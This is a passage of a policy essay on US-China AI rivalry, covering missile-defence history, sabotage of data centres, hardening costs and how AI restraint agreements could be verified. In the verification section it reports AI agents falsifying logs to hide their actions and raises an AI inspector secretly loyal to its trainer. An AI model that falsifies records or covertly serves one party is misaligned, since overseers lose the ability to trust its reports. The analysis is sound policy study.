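Limits on offensive weapons have also ended, as New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, blames the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. It doubts that arms control between two superpowers can be adapted to three. Safeguard faced an early form of this problem. Washington justified the shield as a defence against China, but it also worried Moscow. Today, any shield big enough to matter against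 either China or Russia will worry the other.

### Agreement or weak technology?

The two superpowers may have stayed vulnerable because they agreed to. On this reading, they came to understand that missile defences were dangerous, signed a treaty to limit them and kept it for thirty years. The treaty should then have slowed the race in missiles, and its end should have set off a race to build defences. Alternatively, they may have stayed vulnerable because defence cost too much and let too many missiles through. In that case, the treaty recorded a choice that both would have made anyway, and a state would abandon it as soon as it thought a defence would work.

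Most of the record fits the second explanation. Eisenhower refused to deploy Nike-Zeus, an early system, twelve years before there was a treaty. It had to fire before incoming warheads reached the atmosphere, when decoys look the same as warheads, and the plan was to use three interceptors on each missile. Its successor could wait for the air to slow the decoys down, but the defenders had to divide their batteries among cities in advance, while the attacker could concentrate on any one of them. Congress scrapped even the single site that the treaty allowed. After 2002 the United States was free to build whatever it liked, yet for more than twenty years it built only a few dozen interceptors.

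Both governments' own advisers estimated that a shield was worth less to either government than it cost. On those estimates, restraint was the better choice even without a promise, and the 1972 treaty required very little sacrifice. The earlier shield game, in which each state gains by building a shield whatever the other does, therefore does not really describe 1972.

The ABM Treaty still removed one reason for arming, because it was a ban that both sides could check. Governments that cannot see what a rival will do tend to prepare for the worst. In a 1966 memorandum, McNamara told Johnson to assume that the Soviets would have shields around their major cities by the early 1970s, which they never did. By then the Americans had spent about $1.2 billion in five or six years on ways to get through enemy defences, and they had planned missiles with three warheads each, partly to beat a shield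 that did not exist. The treaty came too late to stop the new warheads, and both sides went on adding them through the 1970s. Kosygin had been right that limits on defence alone would leave the offensive race running. The ABM Treaty was permanent, but the matching limits on missiles were temporary and did not cover the number of warheads on each.

So the treaty calmed a race that weak technology had already slowed. Neither reading explains Golden Dome very well, since the United States is paying for a shield that cannot yet work as intended. Apparently, a government will fund a defence if it believes the defence will work.

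The two readings imply different behaviour once defence becomes feasible. If agreement kept defences limited, governments that value mutual vulnerability should tighten the rules as the technology improves, for instance by banning tests earlier. If the technology's weakness kept them limited, governments should leave the treaty. The closest thing to a trial came in 2001, when Washington decided that it could and should stop a handful of missiles from a small state, gave six months' notice and withdrew from the ABM Treaty. That is one case, with a weakened Russia on the other side, but it fits the second reading and bodes badly for MAIM. If states promise to leave data centres exposed while tunnels are slow and expensive to build, that is weak evidence of what they will do once tunnels are cheap. In the sabotage game, too, exposure stops being the best choice as hardening improves.

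### Could AI make a shield or a disarming strike work?

Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with the only superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. They mention advanced anti-missile technology, but their argument depends more on how quickly such a state could invent new weapons than on any one weapon.

Fearon replies that a state would need either a strike that destroys virtually all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect shield. To carry out such a strike, the attacker has to find submarines, trucks, bombers and buried stockpiles and hit them all at about the same time, which requires combining signals from a great many sensors into one reliable picture. The RAND researcher Edward Geist has argued that this problem may be impossible for any computer to solve, and the target can make it harder by adding decoys. Geist and Moon's *What Even Superintelligent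 Computers Can't Do* (2025), which Fearon cites, looks more generally for limits that physics and the theory of computation place on advanced AI.

A problem that is intractable in general may still have a good approximate answer in a particular case, so the theory does not settle the matter. But an approximate answer is of little use to an attacker who must not miss. If a strike depends on 200 steps, each 99% reliable, the chance that all of them work is about 13%. To raise it to 95%, each step would have to work about 99.97% of the time. The failures might not be independent, and a clever planner would build in spares. But nobody could know the true figures because, as Fearon stresses, nobody can test such a strike in advance.

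Fearon expects a cyberattack on a rival's command system to disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. The rival could also protect launch orders with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes, which no AI can read over a network.

Fearon finds a perfect shield even less likely than a perfect strike. Some missiles can already change course unpredictably on the way down, and others can travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit. Large numbers of either would overwhelm the defender's sensors, especially with decoys among them. Better AI would probably make interceptors cheaper, but it would also make missiles cheaper if both sides had it. Nitze's test compares the two costs, so AI would make a shield more viable only if it helped the defender much more than the attacker, or if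 only the defender had it.

A first strike and a missile shield could work together, though Fearon treats them separately, as two things that would each have to be almost perfect. If a strike destroyed 90% of an arsenal of 600 warheads and a shield then stopped 90% of the rest, six would arrive. Losing six cities would be a catastrophe that no sane leader would choose in peacetime, but a leader who expected the other side to fire first in a crisis might accept it. Two systems that are each far from perfect could therefore weaken deterrence more than Fearon suggests, which is a reason for Russia and China to worry about the combination of Golden Dome and American AI.

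The main disagreement is about time. Fearon answers each imagined threat with a countermeasure, as though the two sides took turns. Hendrycks and Khoja imagine one side making many advances in the time the other makes one. If one side's military research ran ten or fifty times faster, a countermeasure that took the other side a decade to develop, as new kinds of missile often do, would arrive far too late.

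Many of Fearon's countermeasures do not take a decade, however, and states do not need AI to carry them out. A government can already disconnect its command systems, print its code tables and buy decoys. If it feared that AI would make submarines easy to detect at sea, it could move its missile submarines into a large lake, and Fearon relays a suggestion of Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A state that took these steps early would leave a faster rival much less to exploit. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is most convincing for a government that waits to see whether the threat is real.

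AI could also help states hide their nuclear forces. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes a long contest between hiding these forces and finding them. AI might find submarines by tiny changes in water temperature, but it could also insert false images into satellite feeds or send out underwater drones that imitate a submarine. The institute expects any decisive lead to be short-lived and hard to recognise at the time. This uncertainty might discourage a first strike, since the attacker could never be sure what it had found, but it might also push both sides to build more weapons and spy more aggressively.

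Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI makes one more likely to succeed. The greater danger is a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. Sensible precautions can add to that danger. A government that expects an attack on its leaders or communications may decide to let machines order retaliation. The Modern War Institute suggests that Golden Dome could push rivals to do this. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system for retaliating if a strike cuts off the leadership, and North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Measures like these could preserve deterrence against a much cleverer enemy, but they would also make it harder to stop a launch triggered by a false alarm.

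## How well AI projects and societies can be defended

In the sabotage game, d is the chance that a hardened AI project survives an attack. No government is known to have tried to wreck a rival's most advanced AI work, so estimates of d have relied mostly on argument. In 2026 a war in the Gulf gave some evidence of what drones do to large data centres, and a researcher modelled how much losing computing power would delay work on superintelligence. Both suggest that an attacker could easily damage an AI project but would find it hard to stop one.

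### The strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Both countries host American forces, and Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists structural damage, lost power and water damage from the fire-suppression systems. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* rates the damage as moderate but the disruption as extensive, because banks and consumer services relied on the sites.

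The effects outlasted the attack by months. AWS divides each region into zones that are supposed to take over if another fails, but in April a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole region went offline. AWS told customers in September that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). It promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027, nearly a year after the first strike.

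Most customers avoided the permanent loss. The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that after the first strike AWS advised customers to move their work, and that most had done so before Bahrain went offline. An AI company could similarly protect a trained model by keeping copies in distant places, but it could not copy its chips, transformers and cooling equipment. A project that lost its main site would therefore still have its model but could not resume work quickly.

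Although the strikes are good evidence that data centres are fragile, they are poor evidence that anyone would dare to attack one in the United States or China. Iran was already at war with the United States, whereas a Chinese leader who bombed an American data centre would be starting a war. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that being on home soil will protect American and Chinese sites from all but the most aggressive attacks.

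The Emirates responded by planning stronger physical protection for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, which they had intended to build on a single site of 26 square kilometres. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the campus will now probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground construction, with the most sensitive data inside mountains. Hiding the campus looks less promising, because in April Iran's armed forces released a map of its location, which had not been public.

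Nobody has published what the changes will cost or how long they will take. The Emirates have no dispute with China that would make the construction itself alarming, but their partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, so American companies may learn to build protected AI sites for reasons unrelated to a race against China.

### How long an attack would delay a project

The researcher's model starts from the computing power needed to train a system at a chosen level, such as a superintelligence. It projects how much computing power each country will have, using forecasts of chip production and estimates of national shares. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed, and algorithms improve faster when more computing power is available for experiments. To simulate an attack, the researcher removed some of a country's computing power, ran the projection again and measured how much later the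 country reached the chosen level. The simulated attacks ranged from a single strike to a sustained campaign that also cut the supply of new chips.

The researcher's rule of thumb is that an attack causes a delay of one to five years. An attack in the last year before superintelligence never caused a delay of more than three years. A single strike caused surprisingly little delay, even if it destroyed 90% of a country's computing power, because factories deliver more computing power each year than the year before.

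A simplified example shows why. Suppose a country's computing power doubles every year and an attack destroys 90% of it. Over the next year, new deliveries equal everything the country had before the attack, so it ends the year with 1.1 times its old total instead of twice, about ten months behind schedule. After two years it has 3.1 times its old total instead of four times, and is about four months behind.

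The victim can also make better use of the chips that survive. Normally, many companies share a country's AI chips and use some of them to serve customers. After an attack, the government could give most of the remaining chips to the leading project, and the researcher assumed it would give nine-tenths. Suppose the leading company had held 25% of national computing power and used nine-tenths of that, or 22.5% of the national total, for research. If an attack destroyed three-quarters of the country's computing power, the leading project would get nine-tenths of the remaining 25%, the same amount as before. In the mildest scenarios, an attack could leave the leading project better off, because it would give the government a reason to take over everyone else's chips.

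These estimates assume that the victim keeps paying. The researcher concedes that investors and insurers would avoid new data centres after an attack, so the government would have to step in. Pooling nine-tenths of the surviving chips would also be difficult, since they are in different companies' buildings and run services that the rest of the economy needs. Real delays could therefore be longer. The model also leaves out cyberattacks and the loss of skilled staff.

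However, an attacker would struggle to do as much damage as the model assumes, because it would have to hit several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country. The researcher considers this enormously difficult for the United States and almost infeasible for China, whose forces have less reach overseas and whose AI industry depends on imported chips. So China, which has more reason to fear falling behind, is also less able to attack.

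An AI project is hard to stop because an attack mostly destroys things that money can replace. The trained models, the methods and the people who understand them can survive elsewhere, and each efficiency improvement reduces the number of chips the project must replace.

Whether a delay defeats a dash depends on what happens in the meantime. ChinaTalk put China six or seven months behind, so a two-year delay to American projects would give China the lead if its own projects continued unharmed. But the United States would then have the same motive to attack, and could delay China in return. If nobody used the time to reach an agreement, the dash would come later. In the game, d is low for a project that has to finish within a year and much higher for one that can wait five years.

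A state that wanted to hold its rival back indefinitely would have to keep attacking. If each attack gained two years and carried a 5% risk of a major war, ten years of delay would take five attacks, with a combined risk of 23%. The researcher also thinks time gained by force is worth less than time gained by agreement. The victim would probably move its work to guarded military sites and concentrate on weapons for defeating the attacker, which would leave it with less time and inclination to make its AI safe.

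The model's results fit the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which sabotage slowed both countries but stopped neither. MIRI calls this dynamic stable, though the race continued at a slower pace. MIRI allows that cautious leaders might hold back if they were nearly certain to lose a huge investment, even when the gamble looked worthwhile on average. Rendall and colleagues are also unsure whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme.

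### What hardening costs

The case for treating AI projects as vulnerable is still strong, especially over the next two or three years. The Modern War Institute describes plans for American campuses that would each draw seven to eleven gigawatts, when one gigawatt can power a city. Each campus would be a large, fixed target that depends on local power and water. According to Brookings, hardening such a site is possible but expensive, and might still fail against a long campaign of cheap drone attacks or a power cut.

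Digital security is also weak. RAND researchers have defined five levels of security for AI companies, from basic precautions at level 1 to protection against the most capable states at level 5. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), no company met level 3 in July 2025, so none could reliably keep out criminal gangs or disloyal employees. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) adds that parts from China could provide hidden access to American data centres, and that avoiding this risk would involve "hard trade-offs".

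Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, think the gap between AI adoption and AI security is still widening. They consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. The group's top priority was a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI, ahead of any technical protection. Several of the authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security and could profit from the recommendations. But their top priority is a job for governments, which suggests that people who know the defences well do not expect them to be enough on their own.

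The most detailed plan for better protection is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for level 5. It describes an attacker with about 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion, and several years to spend on one operation. The task force behind it wants AI companies to be able to withstand such an attacker by 2028 or 2029. Amodei's account of how fast AI progressed in 2026 suggests the most dangerous period could start earlier.

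Much of the work has to start years ahead, because companies need new buildings and chip makers need years to add the right security features. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely partly on a separate processor to protect their memory, and chip makers generally design commercial chips on the assumption that no attacker can physically reach them. There is also no known way to reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has corrupted, and private companies may not be able to vet their staff thoroughly enough without the government's help.

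The draft would also slow research. A company's most advanced work would be held on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, the computers that handle the most valuable models would run only code that the company had tested and approved. Only staff with the highest level of clearance could enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and they would have to work in pairs.

If these rules slowed a leading company's research by 20% while its rival kept working at full speed, a lead of six and a half months would disappear in about 32 months. A 40% slowdown would erase it in about 16. Hardening therefore erodes the lead more in a long race than in a short one. The loss would be smaller if better security also stopped the rival from copying the leader's work. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that such copying has roughly halved China's delay.

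Protection against theft can also conflict with protection against missiles. A government that fears missiles wants to spread its AI work over many sites, but to prevent theft, the draft standard requires each group of computers that handles the most valuable models to stay inside one building and tightly limits how much data can leave it. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make it impossible to train one model across distant sites, at least with current methods. A state that wanted both protections would have to choose between them, develop new training methods, or put everything in one very well-defended place.

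The task force also wants companies to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. This would let them postpone much of the cost of hardening, but it would make an agreement to stay exposed more fragile. A rival that wanted more than six months' warning would have to object to the preparations, even though the companies might only be guarding against criminals.

Tunnels and guards do not protect an AI project's supplies from trade restrictions. According to the website War on the Rocks, China's export controls on critical minerals have already delayed American data-centre projects and raised their costs. The American government similarly restricts the chips that China can buy. Each government can therefore slow the other's AI projects without attacking anything, and at much less risk than the saboteurs in the game face.

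### When more investment favours the defender

Better AI will help both those who attack a society's hospitals and networks and those who defend them, so the outcome depends on which side gains more as both improve. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance changes when both sides invest more, rather than who has the advantage today.

Researchers have found that extra investment often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. In a ground invasion, if both armies are tiny and the border is long, the attacker has the advantage because it can walk through a gap. As both armies grow, the defender eventually has enough soldiers to cover the whole border. Software can follow the same pattern, because a program has a limited number of flaws for the defender to find and fix.

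In a hypothetical example, a program has ten flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently with equal resources, so each has the same chance of finding any given flaw. The attacker succeeds if it finds at least one flaw that the defender has not fixed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance of success if the defender fixes every flaw it finds | Attacker's chance if the defender fixes half of them |
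|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | more than 99% |
| 99% | 10% | more than 99% |

In the middle column, better tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws. After that they help the defender, who finds and fixes nearly everything. In the right-hand column, better tools always help the attacker. A little algebra shows that better tools can start to help the defender only if it fixes more than half of the flaws it finds.

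That condition fits the contrast Hendrycks and colleagues draw between web browsers and water systems. A browser is close to the middle column, while an old control system in a waterworks may be close to the right-hand one. The same improvement in AI could therefore make browsers safer and waterworks more vulnerable. A government might protect its population better by paying for repairs than by building better tools for finding flaws.

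### Software

In the opinion article *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) argues for investment in AI that detects and stops attacks. Banks already use early forms to spot fraudulent payments within milliseconds, and email companies use them to catch phishing. The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, showed that AI systems could find and repair software faults automatically. In the example, automatic repair matters more than automatic discovery because it moves a defender from the right-hand column towards the middle one.

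Defenders can also use formal proofs, a tool that attackers lack. A test checks a program on some inputs, whereas a formal proof can show that a certain kind of failure is impossible on every input it covers. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Checking the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its AI, Claude, had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to repair faults it found.

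In the example, proofs would remove flaws before the search starts. If they eliminated nine of the ten, the attacker's chance of success could never exceed 25%, however good the tools were. But Gekker and colleagues warn that AI-written code can spread unsafe software faster. If there were twenty flaws instead of ten, and each side found 90% of them, the attacker's chance would rise from 61% to 85%.

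A proof protects only against the failures it covers. One of Anthropic's examples rules out crashes from memory errors in certain test programs, for inputs up to a set size. It would not stop an employee from giving a password to a stranger. A proof for a modern software library also does not help a hospital that still runs old software. Nouri points out that small utilities, schools and local governments will need ready-made tools and public support. The best-defended parts of a society may therefore improve quickly while the attacker turns to the rest.

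Formal proofs that software is secure can protect a hospital's records, but they can also protect a data centre from foreign spies, which is awkward for rival states. Gekker and colleagues put such proofs among their ten most important priorities, partly to prevent unauthorised copying of AI models. A government could leave its data centres out of a programme to secure the country's software, but its AI companies would want the same proofs and would probably get them first.

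### Biology

In biology, a defender cannot protect everyone at once. A software fix can reach millions of computers overnight at almost no cost, whereas a vaccine needs trials, factories and people to give it. AI may greatly shorten vaccine design but shorten trials, manufacturing and delivery less. For the shift towards defence that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe to happen in biology, governments would have to invest in those slower stages too.

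Attackers also face physical limits. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. However, Nouri reports that in safety tests, Anthropic's Opus 4 model, also from 2025, gave detailed instructions for acquiring dangerous viruses. The two findings are compatible, because instructions are of limited use to people without practical skill.

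Neither finding offers much reassurance about newer models. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, treats the model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold for biology, which covers known weapons rather than new ones. The novices in the trial had weaker AI help, and people with some training might have gained more from it.

The most promising defence is to stop attackers before they make a pathogen. Nouri suggests building AI into DNA manufacturing to compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and stop production if it finds a match. Many attackers would have to pass this point, so defenders would have less to guard. Screening works well only if nearly every manufacturer takes part. The United States and China would both gain from universal screening, but neither can achieve it alone, because a laboratory in one country can order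 DNA from another.

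## Whether restraint and exposure can be checked

An inspector can test whether a company screens its DNA orders by ordering a dangerous sequence and seeing whether the company refuses. There is no such easy test of whether a country is holding back from superintelligence or leaving its AI projects open to attack. Inspectors would have to learn what happens inside some of the rival's most valuable buildings, and the rival would have reasons, some of them innocent, to keep inspectors out.

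The two kinds of agreement require a state to reveal different things.

| | Agreement not to build | Agreement not to harden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many exist and who holds them, because a hidden stock could do the forbidden work | The same, because a hidden project is already protected |
| Sites | Where the large ones are | Where the large ones are, and whether anyone is digging new ones |
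| Computing use | What the chips are doing, which is the main question | Enough to tell a dash from ordinary work before anyone attacks |
| Protection | Little, as long as inspectors can get in | How deep, how well guarded and how easy to hack each site is, which is the main question |

The second agreement, to stay open to sabotage, looks easier to check where it covers buildings, because satellites can spot a tunnel much as they once counted missile launchers. They cannot show how well a network is protected. To prove that a network is still vulnerable, its owner would have to let the rival break in. That would reveal the flaw the rival had used, and the owner could then repair it. Each side would therefore prefer to keep its abilities secret, and neither could be sure that its way in would still work next year. Any written proof of a project's weaknesses would also help any other attacker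 who obtained it.

### What outsiders can see

Jason Ross Arnold, the political scientist who wrote the AI Frontiers essay on observability, thinks two kinds of mistake could be disastrous under MAIM. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what was really a national cloud-computing service. Or it might miss a new way of designing models and let China reach superintelligence unopposed.

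MAIM relies mainly on watching chips, computing power and data centres. Arnold thinks better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much, and they are harder to see. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent far less than its American competitors, senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. But DeepSeek was catching up with companies that were already ahead, which weakens the example. A state that wanted to turn a clever algorithm into a decisive advantage would still want as many chips as it could get.

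Speed is a bigger problem, since a breakthrough might be over before spies understood it. Arnold describes how this could make both sides reckless. Each government reasons that its rival will attack if the rival thinks that government's project is nearly finished, so each is tempted to attack first.

AI development is also spread out. Arnold counts at least a dozen American companies developing the most advanced models, some of them at several sites, and more in allied countries. Chinese companies publish more of their models but are probably harder to infiltrate, because they have closer ties to the government. The two countries would therefore not be able to monitor each other equally well, and the one less able to monitor the other would have more to fear from an agreement.

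Arnold's remaining worry is about spying itself. An agent who copies a company's records to gauge its progress may also bring home its methods. Governments that expect this will keep more secrets, and may spread false information to make their own progress look slower.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. If an intelligence agency assesses 50 large AI sites a year and wrongly judges a harmless one to be dangerous 2% of the time, it will raise about one false alarm a year. If a real dash happens once a decade, about ten out of eleven alarms will be false, even if the agency never misses one.

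Hendrycks and Khoja give Arnold the same answer they give the RAND critics, that any race to superintelligence carries the risk of a mistaken attack. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leading models. But even if every strategy carries this risk, some depend more on good information than others. Protecting its warheads and hospitals makes a state safer even if it knows nothing about its rival's progress, whereas a state that relies on sabotage has to know where and when to strike.

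### Getting the first inspection

MIRI objects that a state may need inspections to make the very threat that is meant to win them, so such information might never improve. But states begin with some information. Since a one-in-four chance of timely detection was enough to discourage hardening in the sabotage game, a government with mediocre spies could make a rough threat, gain a little access and use it to make a more precise threat. This is plausible for tunnels and very large data centres, but doubtful for automated research, which might look like ordinary programming until late in the process.

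MIRI's solution was to threaten something other than the suspect project. The trade restrictions that the two governments already use against each other could serve this purpose. When Washington tightened its chip rules in November 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Beijing's suspended ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to resume later that month. Either side could offer to ease its restrictions in return for inspections, but the reported bargaining has been about trade and technological leadership. MIRI adds that anything a state reveals under pressure needs especially close scrutiny, since a reluctant host has every reason to mislead inspectors.

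### Finding and sealing the chips

Chips are a sensible place to start because large AI projects need many of them. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Cables carry signals at about two-thirds of that speed, so the practical limit is about 1,000 kilometres. Using several servers can narrow down the location further. The method can show that a chip is in the right country, but not what it is computing.

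Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it was building location software that customers could choose to install, but smugglers are unlikely to install it. In November 2026 the company was under scrutiny over the alleged smuggling of its best chips, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

A more ambitious idea is to build the checks into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie describe "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a second processor sits beside each AI chip inside a sealed case. If somebody tampers with the case, the device disables itself. The second processor can certify what the chip has done and, in stricter versions, block work that breaks agreed rules.

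Beijing and Washington would each hesitate to trust a processor designed in the other's country. People have long suspected that the American National Security Agency secretly weakened two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the rivals could design the processor together and justify each choice to one another. Alternatively, each could make its own processor, and every device would contain both and lock if their outputs differed.

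Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, resident staff from each bloc, and random allocation of devices to customers, so that nobody could order a doctored batch. Laboratories would take apart about one device in a thousand. If a state had doctored 10,000 devices for a secret training run, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. The chance falls to 63% with 1,000 doctored devices and about 10% with 100. A single doctored device could be enough to steal a model, and the chance of catching it is 0.1%.

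None of this is close to use between rival governments. In 2025 some commercial chips had some of the necessary features, but their makers had built them hurriedly and for lower stakes. The 2026 advances in machine-written proofs should help with the processor's software. Aarne and Petrie expect the sealed case to be harder, because the science of physical security is less developed. Even after the new devices went on sale, most of the world's computing power would still be in older chips, which governments would have to register and monitor.

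### How good the checks must be

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to ask when such an agreement would hold. Two powers have already signed it, and each can keep it or secretly break it. Keeping it is worth 1 to each. If either breaks it, a race follows:

- U is the value of winning the race safely.
- p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe.
- s is the chance that the state that cheated first wins, if there is no catastrophe.

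Defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. Cheating is therefore a bad bet when

U × (1 − p) × s < 1.

Aarne and Petrie think U is at most about 1.5, because states care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more, and that p is at least 10%. With those values, the agreement holds as long as s, the cheat's chance of winning, is below 74%. Inspection helps by lowering s. If the rival discovers the cheating at once and joins the race, s stays near 50%, whereas a long secret head start might push it above 74%.

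| Value of winning (U) | Limit on s if the risk of catastrophe is 5% | If it is 10% | If it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 88% | 93% | no limit |
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |

Inspectors can work slowly if leaders have modest ambitions, but not if leaders think victory is worth twice as much as peace. In one respect, Aarne and Petrie understate how stable their agreement is. They write that no head start is tempting once p exceeds 1/U, but their formula puts the cut-off at 1 − 1/U. When U is 1.5, the cut-off is a 33% risk, not 67%.

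Treating defeat by a human rival as no better than defeat by a hostile AI also makes the agreement look too stable. Aarne and Petrie admit that most governments would rather lose to the human rival. If defeat by that rival were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit of 74% would fall to 68%.

The same formula shows why a leader might refuse to sign. At a 10% risk, a state with an 80% chance of winning the race expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, from staying out, slightly more than the 1 it would get by joining. Its rival could persuade it to join with concessions worth a little more than 0.08. Without them, the state would join only if it thought the risk was above about 17%.

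If chips only report violations of an agreement, both sides keep large amounts of unrestricted computing power, and they could immediately turn all of it to the most dangerous work if the agreement collapsed. Chips that prevent violations avoid this until one state finds a flaw in them and can race ahead while its rival's chips remain restricted.

### Inspectors who keep secrets

Human inspectors could visit a data centre, count its chips and compare the total with a register. They could also check whether its power use matched the declared work. But to learn whether the chips were training a forbidden model, they would have to see code and data that the company guards, and an inspector who understood them could take the ideas back to their own country.

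Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could eventually read everything inside the building and send out only a brief verdict, such as whether the work had broken the rules. Arnold objects that this tool does not exist and might arrive only after AI has passed the thresholds that matter. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that research since their first paper gave an "early yet promising picture" of both location checks and AI-assisted inspection.

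Progress since then makes it easier to imagine an AI that can audit a large body of code, but it also gives new reasons for doubt. In the Hugging Face incident, nearly 700 AI agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. An inspector that relied on such logs could mistakenly report that nothing had happened. The inspector might also be unreliable, or secretly loyal to whoever trained it, so both governments would have to examine it as suspiciously as they would a foreign processor.

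### Keeping out everyone else

A project that is exposed to a rival may also be exposed to thieves and terrorists. Hendrycks proposes security strong enough to stop terrorists but not superpowers, roughly level 3 of RAND's five levels. No AI company had reached that level by July 2025, so following his advice would at first mean improving security, which hardly anyone opposes.

Keeping criminals out while leaving openings for a rival superpower becomes harder as attackers improve. Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking into a project costs $100 million, which a superpower can afford but a gang with $10 million cannot. If AI does most of the hacking and cuts the cost to $10 million, the gang can get in too. The owner then has to strengthen its defences just to keep the same people out, and its rival may think the new defences are aimed at it. Some hackers also work for governments that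 are neither terrorists nor superpowers. North Korea, for example, could use many of the openings that an American company left for China.

A network that is open enough for a rival to sabotage is usually also open enough for someone else to steal from, because a saboteur has to disable much of a large project to stop it, while a thief may need only one machine. A company could reduce the risk of theft by limiting how much data can leave the building, but this would also make it harder for the rival to see what was going on inside.

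Physical attack makes it easier to leave a data centre exposed to superpowers but not to terrorists, because terrorists do not have long-range missiles. A data centre above ground could have excellent cybersecurity and still be exposed to a great power. This is the safest kind of exposure to leave open, but a missile strike is the form of sabotage most likely to start a war. Great powers are also no longer the only ones with drones, as the attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed.

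Hardware guarantees offer a different solution, which is to let a rival disable a state's chips without leaving the building that houses them open to attack. In one of Aarne and Petrie's designs, a group of major states has to sign each update to the rules that chips follow, and a chip without a current update locks itself. A state that caught its rival cheating could refuse to sign. A terrorist without a signing key could not do this, whatever the building's other defences.

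A state that had secretly freed its own chips could blackmail the others by threatening not to sign, which would shut theirs down. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some fraction of the group extend the old rules. This does not help much with only two rivals, because if one signature is enough, neither can stop the other from extending the rules, and if both are required, either can still blackmail the other. A more promising variation would limit the veto to chips for AI research and keep those that run hospitals and banks under a basic set of permanent rules, so that no state's whole economy would depend on its rival's signature.

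### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement gives neither side a way to check the other. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) discusses it alongside the statements of 2026.

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent called it very important to move "from opaque to more transparency". Neither government was seeking an agreement not to build AI. In the same week, the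 Chinese news site ifeng reported that the Trump administration had rejected the industry's calls to slow down, and that China's foreign ministry had also rebuffed them and warned against spreading panic.

At the Washington summit that followed, the two sides agreed on the incident channel and on speeding up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Lonergan classes the results as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and less likely to misread each other. They have no provisions for verification or enforcement.

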